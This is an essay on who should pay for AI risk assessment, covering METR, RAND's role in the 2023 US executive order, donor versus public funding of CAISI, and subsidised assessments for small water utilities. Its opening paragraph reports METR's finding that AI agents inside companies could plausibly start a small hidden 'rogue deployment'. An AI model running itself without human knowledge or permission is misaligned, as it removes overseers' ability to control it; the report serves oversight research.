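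In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which covers AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) tells donors that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave its researchers access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" (a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission). The agents could not have hidden a large one from a company actively looking for it. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

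METR has about as much access to AI companies' non-public evidence as a grant-funded body can get, but that access depends on the companies' consent. METR (2026) wrote a private report for each company. The company could then decide what non-public evidence to release, but it had no editorial control over the public report. Officials who read the public report therefore see less evidence than METR did and have to trust its judgement about the rest.

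METR is also "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", its head, Beth Barnes, wrote in a forum post (*ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*). At the time, METR accepted limited donations from individual employees of AI companies. It has since barred gifts from staff at the leading developers, but it still relies on free access to their models. A company that disliked one assessment could refuse to take part in the next.

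### RAND and the 2023 executive order

RAND, a large American research organisation, has the best-documented claim to have shaped a government decision through donor-funded analysis of AI. Its work is funded by both public and private money, since it also manages four research centres for the federal government.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 (Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023)) and $10.5 million that October (Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023)). RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both gifts at his discretion, and put part of each into a fund for research that policymakers needed. Two later gifts, of $2.5 million and $6 million, came on the same terms. Open Philanthropy explained in *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships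 and Research 2024* (2024) that Matheny's earlier work in government and at a think tank had impressed it.

In October 2023 Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action", which he expected from the White House the following week (Washington Examiner, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*). President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October.

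Outsiders can check part of the claim about the order because a RAND scientist had publicly made similar proposals six weeks earlier. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) gave a Senate subcommittee six recommendations, including a safe harbour in which companies and agencies could share safety problems. The table compares the other five with *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), treating the two on gene synthesis as one.

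| Subject | Alstott's proposal | Executive order |
|---|---|---|
| Computing clusters | Report those with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips | Report those able to perform more than 10^20 operations a second |
| Security of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developers must keep them secure | Developers must report how they protect them |
| Safety tests | Independent assessment, with unsafe models held back | Developers must report the results of their own tests |
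| Gene synthesis | Suppliers must check customers and screen orders | A framework to encourage screening, which federally funded researchers' suppliers must follow |

The most striking match is the threshold of 10^26 operations, a measure of the computing used to train a model. Other thresholds were possible, and the EU chose 10^25 in its AI Act. But there were few round numbers just above the largest models of 2023, so two groups looking for one could have chosen 10^26 separately.

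The order also left out the most demanding proposals in Alstott's testimony, which were independent assessors and a way to stop the release of an unsafe model. It required only reports from developers. Its threshold for clusters was higher than in the testimony. The best AI chips of 2023 performed one or two quadrillion operations a second, so a cluster would have needed 50,000 to 100,000 of them to reach the threshold.

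More direct evidence comes from a hostile letter to Matheny by Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. Cruz wrote that the order captured all six recommendations, which is too strong given the comparison on safety tests. He also cited Politico's reporting that RAND staff, including its senior information scientist, had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section that contains every provision in the table. According to the letter, a RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but his staff could still have supplied drafts without him.

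RAND therefore very probably contributed to the text, but the order might have been the same without it. Before joining RAND, Alstott had worked at the White House and the National Security Council, and may have been developing ideas that officials there already held. Officials also had other advisers. *Senate Hearing 118-136* (U.S. Senate, 2023) lists witnesses from two other think tanks at the same hearing. It is also unclear whether Open Philanthropy's money paid for the drafting, since its gifts supported several broad programmes.

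The evidence for the claim about export controls is largely Matheny's own statement. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) quotes a description of Ben Buchanan, then a White House adviser, as "one of the key architects" of the limits on selling advanced chips to China. RAND's analysis may have changed Buchanan's mind, supplied a detail or supported a policy he already favoured.

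President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, so whatever RAND added to it did not last long. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, reproduced by the think tank CNAS (2025), lists the repeal under the removal of red tape.

### Proving that officials used the analysis

Institutes can offer four kinds of evidence that officials used their work: a citation, a consultation, adopted wording and a changed decision. The differences matter to donors because only a changed decision is an outcome on the results chain.

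A citation shows that someone in government, perhaps only a staff member, knew of the work, but not necessarily that they agreed with it. Cruz's letter, for example, cites several RAND publications to attack them.

Consultation is better evidence, since officials have spent time hearing the advice. GovAI has given opinions to the Joint Research Centre and helped draft the code of practice. Anderljung's role in the drafting may well have affected the wording, but GovAI does not identify a passage that he changed or a decision that officials would otherwise have made differently. Its annual report mostly lists papers, events and appointments, which are outputs.

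METR's contract with the AI Office also shows that the office consults it, and the payment suggests that officials want the advice, which a free report cannot show. METR says that at least one government unit uses Hawk, its software for running large numbers of tests, though what the unit decided with the results is unknown. The *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) had told donors that METR's research would feed directly into governments' tracking of risk, and the unit's use of Hawk is a first sign of this.

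FAR.AI's contract guarantees consultation for three years, but outsiders will struggle to find out what effect it has. The Commission keeps the new tests private because developers could otherwise train their models to pass them. If the AI Office restricts a model, its officials may be the only people who know whether FAR.AI's work was decisive.

Unlike the others, RAND can point to similar wording, backed by reports of its drafts. But a drafter may only be putting an official's existing decision into legal language. To show that its advice changed a decision, RAND would need evidence of what the White House had planned before receiving it, such as an earlier draft with a different threshold.

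Officials rarely publish such drafts, and their memories are an imperfect substitute. An official who heard the same proposal from three institutes may not know which one persuaded them. The institutes' own accounts also vary with the audience. Matheny spoke of RAND's influence at a staff meeting, but RAND's spokespeople played it down once journalists began asking about the order.

An agency could collect better evidence with fairly little work. Before a briefing, the official in charge would write down the option they preferred and their reasons, and afterwards record any change. If an institute briefed officials on 20 decisions and they changed course on three, a donor would have a rough count of changed decisions instead of a list of meetings. Some of those changes might have other causes, and officials might be reluctant to admit that an outsider had changed their minds. A contract could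 require these notes, but an institute on a grant would have to persuade the agency to keep them.

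## The case for donor funding and the case for public funding

In some cases, donors already spend more on AI expertise for governments than governments do. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress provided up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's main office for testing advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Supporters of donor funding and supporters of public funding mostly agree that governments need more capacity to assess AI risks. They disagree mainly about how donor funding affects the public budget, both while it lasts and after it ends.

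### Why donors might be the right people to pay

The argument for donor funding is mainly about timing. It depends on the assumptions that AI could do serious harm within a few years, that governments cannot recruit enough specialists by then, and that donors can. If so, governments that wait for a well-funded public agency will not have enough specialists during the years that matter most.

Events in the spring of 2026 lend some support to the first assumption. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. The White House set up a task force within days, but CISA, the agency that defends American infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release.

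Public budgets respond slowly to surprises like this. In June, CAISI's parent agency, NIST, was still preparing its request for the 2028 fiscal year, which begins in October 2027 (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). An official who spotted a new need that month would have waited at least sixteen months for money by the normal route. The wait can be longer because Congress often finishes late. It was still negotiating the 2027 budget in November, after the fiscal year had begun, and the stopgap law that keeps agencies running expires on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. IFP lists some faster routes, such as moving money within NIST or borrowing staff from other agencies, but considers the borrowing too piecemeal to sustain even a small centre.

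Donors are faster, though the common claim that they can move in weeks is generous. Coefficient Giving's first reply alone can take three weeks, and Horizon's fellows start work more than half a year after most of them receive their offers, which is still well under sixteen months.

Pay is the other obstacle. IFP assumes that a typical technical specialist at CAISI would earn $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and would cost about $350,000 a year with overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people and no computing. IFP also says that senior researchers would need salaries above the ordinary cap. In March, NIST (2026) asked its outside advisers how to speed up the hiring of talented AI researchers. Horizon can offer a senior fellow in its fastest programme $250,000, which is closer to what AI companies pay but still far below it.

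Donors can also tolerate failure more easily than officials can. An official whose new scheme fails may have to explain the waste to a legislature, whereas a foundation can fund ten schemes, drop eight and offer the other two to the government. Open Philanthropy's trial of placements followed this pattern except for the handover to government. The trial grew into Horizon, which still depends on donations.

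Trouble at CAISI has given donors another argument, that experts outside the state can keep working when politics disrupts a public agency. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre has lost staff, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. A director hired in April lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and asked its officials to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move there. Some people think the move could bring the centre more influence and money. Even so, METR could publish its Frontier Risk Report in May without asking the White House.

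The weakest assumption in the donors' case is that governments cannot hire. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and former team leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind hold its top scientific posts. Even CAISI, despite its troubles, is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The American shortage is therefore partly a choice by legislators. Donors can fairly reply that they have to plan around the budget Congress passes.

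### Why the state might have to pay

The first argument for public funding is that people whose risk assessments lead a government to restrict a model or reject a supplier should answer to the public. Donors answer only to themselves and their boards. ABC News compares AI with cars, for which a federal agency runs crash tests, publishes the data and sets national safety standards, and few people would want a foundation to run those tests.

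There is also an economic reason for public funding. A good assessment protects everyone, including people who paid nothing towards it, so voluntary giving will probably fund too little assessment. Voluntary giving will also follow donors' interests. A donor can limit itself to global catastrophes, as Coefficient Giving does, but a government also has to deal with local risks, such as a threat to one town's water supply.

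Public agencies can also do things that outsiders cannot. CAISI chairs a task force on national security risks from AI whose members include the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy. A private institute could hardly convene these agencies or gain access to their secret information. But CAISI also relies on outside organisations. NIST lists METR, RAND and SecureBio among those that have agreed to give CAISI access to private benchmarks and data. CAISI would probably test models less well without work that donors have helped to pay for.

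A public agency can also have the powers, staff and access and still have little influence. CAISI appears to have tested one advanced model a few days before the model went offline this year, but Transformer found that the results had little effect on the decision to take it offline, which resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers and several business leaders.

Supporters of public funding also say that it lasts, while donors leave or change their minds. Donors do change course, as Coefficient Giving did this year when it turned away from open applications. It is less clear that public bodies last longer. The most instructive case is an office that Congress created for this purpose and then closed.

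### The Office of Technology Assessment

In the 1960s, congressional committees oversaw a growing research budget with advice from the agencies that would spend it. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) recounts that Charles Mosher, a Republican congressman, called Congress "outmanned and outgunned". Mosher and a Democratic colleague, Emilio Daddario, spent years building support for an independent source of advice, and Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972. The office studied the likely effects of new technologies at committees' request. Twelve members of Congress governed it, six from each chamber, with equal numbers from each party.

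The office's design was close to ideal. It had public money and its own experts, the people who needed the answers chose the questions, and neither party could control it. Congress still cut off its funding in 1995. A new Republican majority had promised to spend less on Congress itself, and critics complained that the office's studies took too long and duplicated the work of other agencies.

Five members of the House, four Democrats and a Republican, introduced a bill on 29 October 2026 to replace the Office of Technology Assessment with a Congressional Office of Technology. The sponsors say that the old office's closure stripped Congress of unbiased expertise just as the digital age began (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition to Create*, 2026). That is an exaggeration, since the Government Accountability Office and the Congressional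 Research Service have filled part of the gap.

They have not filled all of it. Mark Takano, the bill's lead sponsor, had asked a House subcommittee to fund the office two years earlier. In written testimony, Takano (2024) cited a 2019 review that found that Congress still lacked enough direct consultation, quick reports and early warning of new technologies. The reviewers recommended strengthening the two existing bodies and adding an advisory office. Congress gave the two bodies more money but did not add the advisory office.

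*Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the new bill would require staff to answer questions within two weeks. This seems to answer the old complaint about slowness, but two weeks is too short for a serious study of an unfamiliar AI system. The staff could include scientists and engineers on leave from universities, industry or research groups for up to a year. That would make hiring easier, but they would take their expertise with them when they left, as Horizon fellows do. The bill doesn't specify a budget, though the most recent request was for $6 million. Similar bills have failed, and this one had about two months to pass when its sponsors introduced it.

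The office's history weakens the claim that publicly funded capacity lasts. A single budget closed it, and it has stayed closed for 31 years despite regret over the decision. But it ran for more than twenty years, whereas a first grant from Coefficient Giving typically covers one or two.

### What public capacity would cost

The sums under discussion are small for a national government:

| Public body or proposal | Money | Position |
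|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2026 | Up to $10 million, plus part of a $10 million loan | In place |
| CAISI, request for 2027 | $28 million | Congress was still negotiating in November |
| CAISI, House bill | $20 million a year until 2032 | A committee approved it in June |
| CAISI, IFP's estimate of need | $26 million for a minimal centre, $84 million for a full one | Estimate |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year | In place |
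| Congressional Office of Technology | No sum in the bill | Introduced in October |
| State and local AI grants | $55 million over three years | Proposal |

The House bill would write CAISI into law, making it harder for a later administration to abolish, but it would only authorise spending. The money would still have to come through the annual budget. Roll Call reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it, admitting that nobody yet knew the right figure. IFP offers a reasoned estimate of $84 million, based on a list of the centre's duties and on staffing at similar organisations. However, IFP is pressing for a larger budget, and its estimate depends on how many of those duties the centre has to perform itself.

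Even the White House, which wants to cut NIST's total budget by 28% (not counting projects that members of Congress had added), asked for CAISI's budget to grow from $11 million to $28 million. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of its budget that Britain spends on its institute. But the cost of testing a model does not rise with the size of the country, so this comparison does not show that the extra money would be well spent.

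All these bodies serve national governments. For states and cities, the Federation of American Scientists has proposed a three-year federal programme, run by CISA or NIST, with ten statewide pilots that would apparently receive up to $5 million each. A state might use the money to introduce AI into the maintenance of its cities' wastewater plants. It would report the risks it found, which ones it chose to tackle and what it did about them, then report again once the system was running. Part of the money would go towards hiring and keeping AI specialists, and states would share their methods at meetings twice a year and in a public library of templates.

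These requirements would produce better evidence than most donors now collect, because they cover each project from assessment to results. But the programme is narrow. Every pilot would have to address cybersecurity, energy use or privacy, so the risk that a dosing tool misjudges muddy water would not clearly qualify. The funding is also small, since an average state has about 1,000 community water systems and $5 million would provide at most about $5,000 for each over three years. The Federation says covering all fifty states would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which it considers unrealistic for now.

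### Companies as a third payer

AI developers create the risks and have more money than the foundations, so there is a good case for making them pay for risk assessment. In September six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with the president. The White House said on 3 December that they had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies have to choose their auditors before the standards are ready.

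The government may leave even more to the industry. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, who leads the president's AI task force, may let the companies form a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. In early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance with the accord, according to ABC News.

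Outside auditors could spare public agencies some routine work, and they may see internal records that foundation funding could not give anyone access to. But a company that picks and pays its own auditor creates a conflict of interest. The audits will also do little to help a regulator judge an audit's quality, and nothing to help a water utility that is buying a product from another firm.

A compulsory levy would deal with part of the conflict, because companies would pay but a public agency would choose the assessors. Fees from makers of drugs, medical devices, tobacco and other regulated products already supply nearly half the budget of the US Food and Drug Administration. Some developers might not resist a stronger public tester. By August, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

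### Does a grant add to the public budget?

Donor funding adds less than it seems to if the government responds by spending less of its own money. Economists call this crowding out. Suppose a regulator plans to hire six AI specialists, and a donor offers to pay for four more. If the finance ministry then cuts the regulator's own posts from six to four, the regulator ends up with eight specialists, only two more than it would have had without the donor.

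The damage can continue after the grant ends. Over three years, the donor has added six specialist-years. When the donor leaves, the regulator has four specialists instead of the six it would have had, and if the ministry takes three years to restore the two missing posts, the whole gain is lost. If the ministry instead keeps its six posts and is impressed enough by the four extra specialists to make two of their posts permanent, the grant adds twelve specialist-years while it lasts and two more in every year that follows.

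The best-known research on a comparable question concerns health aid to poorer countries. In *The Lancet* in 2010, Chunling Lu and colleagues estimated that each dollar of health aid to a government led it to cut its own health spending by between $0.43 and $1.14, while aid to non-governmental organisations led government spending to rise. Two years later, Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid reanalysed the data in *PLoS Medicine* and found that the estimate of displacement did not hold up once they removed outliers. Displacement is therefore plausible but far from settled.

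It is hard to know how much of this carries over to AI. Health aid can be a large part of a poor country's health budget, and the finance ministry plans around it. Most appropriators would not notice a few fellows in Washington, so they are unlikely to cut funding deliberately in response. If the contrast between governments and non-governmental organisations did carry over, donors would have more reason to worry about free staff inside an agency than about grants to an institute such as GovAI.

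CAISI's budget shows no sign that donor money has displaced much public funding. The White House asked for more money while donors were also spending more, and the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, wanted to go above $20 million. But nobody knows what the budget would have been without the donors. The institutes they fund may have raised it by drawing attention to the risks, or held it down by doing some of the work themselves.

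IFP's estimate contains a small example of the second effect. IFP deliberately assumes a modest staff for research into hidden backdoors and resistance to attack, because outsiders can do much of that work. This division of labour may be sensible, but it means IFP recommends a smaller public budget because others are paying. If they stopped, CAISI's budget would not cover the work they had been funding.

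Some recipients of donor money are still among the strongest advocates of public spending. The Federation of American Scientists, which has received grants from Horizon, wrote the state and local proposal and is campaigning for the new congressional office. It calls outside fellowships in Congress "a good start" and admits that its own AI team is too small for the scale of the problem. A donor who funds such advocacy could add far more to public capacity than one who funds a few salaries, if the legislature eventually agrees.

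### What is left when a grant ends

When a grant ends, the people it supported and the documents it produced remain. Most of Horizon's alumni stay in policy or government, so their knowledge is not lost, although it may move to a different office. Documents last longer but are less useful. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* mentions that the Federation has kept the archive of the Office of Technology Assessment online for decades. Anyone can still read the old studies, but the office closed in 1995 and has no staff to answer questions about newer technologies.

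Donors usually hope that a government will take over the work they fund. Public money now supports the University of Oregon Cyber Risk Clinic, where students and staff assess the cyber security of public organisations. Donors have promoted this model, and Google.org has paid for similar clinics at other American universities. The Oregon clinic works with water and wastewater districts on a two-year award from the federal State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program. This is an encouraging example of a government adopting the idea, but it is weaker evidence that a donor's grant leads to public funding, because the clinic does not say that it ever had a donor of its own.

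METR and FAR.AI come closer. Both relied on donations early on and now hold contracts with the European Commission, though METR still gets most of its money from donors.

A programme can also lose its funding after the government takes it over. The scheme that pays for the Oregon clinic has given states almost $1 billion, but its legal authority was due to expire within months of the start of the clinic's award, and the award ends in May 2027. In September 2025 CISA stopped funding the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which had given state and local governments free help with cyber threats for about two decades, and the centre turned to membership fees. A body that relies on fees will tend to lose the members with the least money. The White House's request for 2027 would end the $175 million programme that advises small manufacturers, but a House committee has put the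 money back.

Because either donors or governments may stop funding this work, some proposals combine both sources. IFP supports the EPIC Act, a bill that would create a foundation through which philanthropists and companies could help NIST. The foundation would pay for fellowships and partnerships, while Congress would continue to fund CAISI's core work. If the donors withdrew, CAISI would lose those additional programs but could still test models. Britain's institute already has a similar arrangement for research, the Alignment Project, which brings together governments, companies and philanthropists to fund work on keeping advanced AI under control (Greenberg, quoting the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving).

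A donor can also make the grant conditional on the agency gradually taking over the cost. It might pay the full $150,000 cost of a specialist in the first year and half in the second, provided that the agency pays the other half and then creates a permanent post. The donor would spend $225,000 and learn after a year whether the agency valued the work enough to share the cost. But an agency with no money to spare could not sign such an agreement, and it may be the agency that most needs the specialist.

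## The case for subsidised risk analysis at small organisations

A three-person water utility cannot afford to hire an AI specialist even half-time, but it may need one for only a week or two, when a vendor offers it an AI tool for dosing chemicals. A donor or government could pay an outside engineer to assess the tool. But the utility already buys its own pumps and chemicals, so supporters of the subsidy have to explain why it would not also buy a worthwhile assessment.

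### Why a utility might not buy its own assessment

This is partly because an assessment has a large fixed cost. The assessor has to learn how the product works and how it fails, regardless of how many customers the utility has. A $12,000 assessment costs $12 per customer at a utility with 1,000 customers and 12 cents at one with 100,000. Real costs rise with size, but more slowly than the number of customers. When New York proposed cyber security rules for water systems in 2025, officials estimated that a list of computer equipment would cost a system serving 3,300 to 50,000 people up to about $25,000, and a larger one up to $135,000, according to The Record's *New York unveils new cyber regulations, $2.5 million grant program*. The larger systems might pay five times as much, but some serve a hundred times as many people.

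Much of the harm from a failure also falls on people outside the organisation, which economists call an externality. Moore (2024), in *Security Economics*, uses this idea to explain why operators of essential services connect industrial controls to the internet against expert advice. Remote control saves them money, publicly known attacks have been rare, and society bears much of the cost of a failure. If a dosing tool let microbes into the water, the utility would pay for repairs and perhaps a fine, while its customers would fall ill and lose wages.

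An externality does not always lead to too little spending. The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness' *Is There a Market Failure In Cybersecurity?* argues that private parties often take harm to others into account without government intervention. A town-owned utility has a particular reason to do so, because its customers elect the people who oversee it. But voters can punish only carelessness they can see, and Moore points out that consumers cannot tell a secure operator from an insecure one.

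Findings about a widely used product also help everyone who uses it. Researchers who discover a flaw in software may gain a reward from the vendor or a reputation, but most of the benefit goes to other users, so Moore expects researchers to do less of this work than society needs. Such knowledge is close to a public good because one utility can use it without leaving less for the next, and it is hard to keep from those who did not pay. Anderson and Newell (2004) give the same reason in *Information programs for technology adoption* for the free energy audits that the US government offers to small factories.

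One example from AI is a model that the software company Epic supplies to hospitals to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that an outside test gave the model a score of 0.63, far below its advertised performance. The score is the chance that the model ranks a patient with sepsis above one without it, so a coin toss would get 0.5. That one test was useful to every hospital with the model. Yet of 2,425 American hospitals that use predictive models, only 61% check accuracy locally and 44% check for bias. Rural hospitals and those in deprived areas do these checks less often than well-resourced ones.

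Vendors have little reason to fill the gap because buyers cannot judge how safe software is and choose on price and features. Moore's *The Economics of Cybersecurity* (2010) argues that poor information may also lead buyers to choose the wrong protection rather than too little. For example, a utility might buy an expensive firewall but never test how its dosing tool responds to a dirty sensor.

### A model of the decision

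Suppose that an assessment costs c and identifies a fix that costs m. The fix avoids expected losses R, which is the size of each possible loss multiplied by its probability and added up. The organisation would bear a share s of those losses itself, and a is the chance that its staff have time to carry out the fix. The organisation buys the assessment if

a(sR − m) > c

and society as a whole gains if

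a(R − m) > c.

In an invented example, an assessment costs $12,000 (c) and leads to a $10,000 fix (m) that avoids $60,000 of losses (R). The utility would bear 30% of those losses (s = 0.3) and is certain to find the time to make the fix (a = 1). It would avoid $18,000 of its own losses by spending $10,000, so the assessment is worth $8,000 to it and it declines to pay $12,000. The assessment is worth $50,000 to society, so a donor who pays for it produces a net gain of $38,000.

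This result is sensitive to s. If the utility bore more than about 37% of the losses, it would buy the assessment itself and the subsidy would add nothing. Estimates of s for AI failures are little more than guesses because such failures have a short history.

The cost of the fix matters just as much. With the other figures unchanged, the free assessment makes a difference only in the second row of this table:

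| Cost of the fix | Without a subsidy | With a free assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Under $6,000 | The utility buys the assessment and makes the fix | It does the same, and the donor has paid its bill |
| $6,000 to $18,000 | The utility does nothing | It makes the fix, and society gains |
| $18,000 to $48,000 | The utility does nothing | It still does nothing, although the fix would be worth making |
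| Over $48,000 | The utility does nothing | It still does nothing, and assessment and fix together would cost more than they save |

The model assumes that the utility can estimate R and m before it pays for the assessment. In practice, a manager may not know that the tool is dangerous, and would then decline to pay for an assessment even if the utility bore all the losses. A free assessment is worth more in that case because it also corrects the manager's mistake about the risk.

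### When a free assessment is wasted

At m = $25,000, the utility will not make the fix even if the assessment is free, because it would spend $25,000 to save itself $18,000. The donor would have paid $12,000 for a report that doesn't change the utility's decision.

The subsidy can also fail to pay off if the operator lacks staff. Suppose m is again $10,000, but the operator is so busy with burst mains that the chance of carrying out the fix is one in five (a = 0.2). The average benefit to society falls to $10,000, which is less than the $12,000 the assessment costs. The subsidy pays off only if that chance is above 24%.

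The energy audits give some idea of how often small organisations act on free advice. Teams of engineering students and faculty from 26 universities visited factories, recommended ways to save energy and telephoned some months later to ask what the managers had done. Each university received about $7,000 per audit, but the programme's whole federal budget came to about $14,000 per factory, which is close to the hypothetical $12,000. Anderson and Newell studied nearly 40,000 recommendations to 9,034 plants between 1981 and 2000. The average project cost $7,400 and was expected to save $5,600 a year, but the plants adopted only 53% of the recommendations. They turned down about three in ten of even those projects that would pay for themselves almost at once.

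The plants kept their energy savings, so they had a stronger reason to act than a utility whose customers would get most of the benefit. They were also much bigger than a three-person utility, with average sales of about $30 million a year. However, managers blamed a lack of staff for only 7% of the projects they rejected, which suggests that a was well above 0.2 at these plants. Anderson and Newell could not tell how many projects would have gone ahead without an audit. Pilots with water utilities give more direct evidence about a.

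### One analysis for fifty utilities

The subsidy is again worthwhile, even at a = 0.2, if utilities share the work. Suppose that studying the product accounts for $10,000 of the $12,000 cost, and studying the local plant for the other $2,000. If 50 utilities use the same tool and split the cost of the product study, each pays $200 for it and $2,200 in total, for an average benefit to society of $10,000.

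Sharing also reduces the need for a donor. At $2,200, the assessment would be worth buying for any utility with a better than 28% chance of carrying out the fix, even with its own money. But 50 small utilities would first have to find one another, agree on an assessor and collect the fees, and each would do better to wait for the others to pay. *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* (2017) describes a similar problem with companies that manage security for many clients. Such a company can take account of the harm that one client's weakness does to the others, but organisations have a reason to join only while the group is small. A donor can avoid this problem by paying for the product study and giving the result to everyone.

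The saving depends on how much of the work is common to all utilities. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* stresses the same dependence on local data that Carollo found at a Texas water plant. A product study could show that a dosing tool fails when the water is muddier than any in its training data, but someone would still have to check how muddy each river gets. If that local work cost $10,000 instead of $2,000, the bill would be $10,200 per utility and the subsidy would no longer be worthwhile at a = 0.2.

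Shared templates are cheaper still. The US Environmental Protection Agency offers small water systems a free checklist for assessing their own risks (EPA, 2024). The Federation of American Scientists proposes a library of templates, which would save states from paying for the same planning twice. But templates mostly supply questions, and a utility with no one who can test software may be unable to answer one like "How does the tool behave when a sensor is dirty?" Participants in the pilots and expert interviews for *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) also said that questions had to be adapted to the organisation, the roles of the people involved and the stage the system had reached. A small utility is therefore likely to benefit more from a product study with answers than from another checklist, even though the study costs more to produce.

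### A legal duty to assess

A government could require the assessment, in which case no donor would be needed. In the first example, the utility would pay $12,000 for an assessment worth $8,000 to it, customers would cover the difference through their bills, and society would still gain $38,000.

American law already imposes such a duty on some utilities. Community water systems serving more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including those to their "electronic, computer, or other automated systems", as the EPA puts it. That wording could well cover an AI dosing tool. But the law requires no particular method, and it exempts smaller systems, which are the least likely to do the work unprompted. The exemption makes some economic sense. At a = 0.2, a duty would not make the assessment any more worthwhile, and the small utility would have to pay for the wasted work.

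A duty to assess risks also doesn't require an organisation to fix them. New York's new rules address this. *New York's New Water Systems and Public Utilities Cybersecurity Regulations* (Copeland, Spencer and Ryan, 2026) explains that drinking water systems above the same 3,300 threshold must review their vulnerabilities at least once a year and begin or complete mitigation of those they find within 120 days. The annual reviews and several other duties apply from 1 January 2027, so there are no results yet. The rules cover only cyber security, so they would apply to an intruder in the dosing tool but probably not to a tool that misread muddy water.

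New York also pays part of the cost, in response to the water industry's complaint that it lacks the money (The Record's *New York cyber regulations for water organizations to take effect in 2027*). The Environmental Facilities Corporation (2026), a state body, offered municipalities up to $50,000 for an assessment and required no local contribution. According to MeriTalk's *New York Awards $9M to Strengthen Cybersecurity at 153 Water Systems*, the state awarded more than $9 million in August to 153 projects, one of which covers a population of only 300. The average award was about $59,000.

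The grants are small compared with the cost of the duty. Officials estimated that compliance could cost a system serving 3,300 to 50,000 people up to $150,000 a year. New York has 281 publicly owned systems of that size, so the total could reach $42 million a year, and the state admits that ratepayers or taxpayers may have to pay the rest. Still, a duty and a subsidy work well together, because the duty reaches utilities that would never have applied for free help and the subsidy answers the objection that they cannot afford to comply. That objection matters politically, as lawsuits by the American Water Works Association, Republican lawmakers and others stopped an earlier federal attempt to impose cyber security rules on water systems.

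Moore also warns that because regulators cannot measure security as they measure pollution, they require procedures and hope that safety follows. Some organisations will then do the minimum. For example, a utility could file a vulnerability analysis every year that nobody at the plant has read.

### Making the vendor liable

If the flaw is in the product, it may be cheaper to make the vendor pay for the harm. Economists recommend placing liability on the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose a vendor had sold a dosing tool to 1,000 utilities and could correct it for $200,000. The correction would cost $200 per utility, compared with $10,000 for each utility that has to protect itself. The utilities would not need to assess that flaw, so it would not matter how busy their operators were.

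Moore's evidence that liability changes behaviour comes from banking in the 1990s. American banks had to refund customers who disputed a card payment, while British banks could often blame the customer for being careless with a PIN. Britain had more fraud per person, which Moore attributes to its banks' weaker incentive to prevent it. The two countries may have differed in other ways, but the example makes it reasonable to expect that vendors would test more carefully if they had to pay for failures.

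Liability works less well for water treatment than for card fraud, because a bank can refund a stolen $200 but money cannot fully undo an outbreak of illness. It may also be hard to prove who was at fault when the vendor's model misread a sensor that the operator had not cleaned. A small vendor might go bankrupt before paying, and the prospect of large claims could keep other small firms out of the market. Software companies have so far managed to disclaim most liability for the safety of their products, and a utility without a lawyer would struggle to negotiate a better contract. Legislators would have to change this, which takes longer than funding an assessment, and the operator would still need to know the tool's limits.

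### Paying for fixes

A donor could also pay for part of the fix. If the fix costs m = $25,000 and a grant covers half, the utility would pay $12,500 to avoid $18,000 in losses, so it would go ahead. The donor would spend $24,500 on the assessment and the grant together. Society would be $23,000 better off after all costs, including the utility's share.

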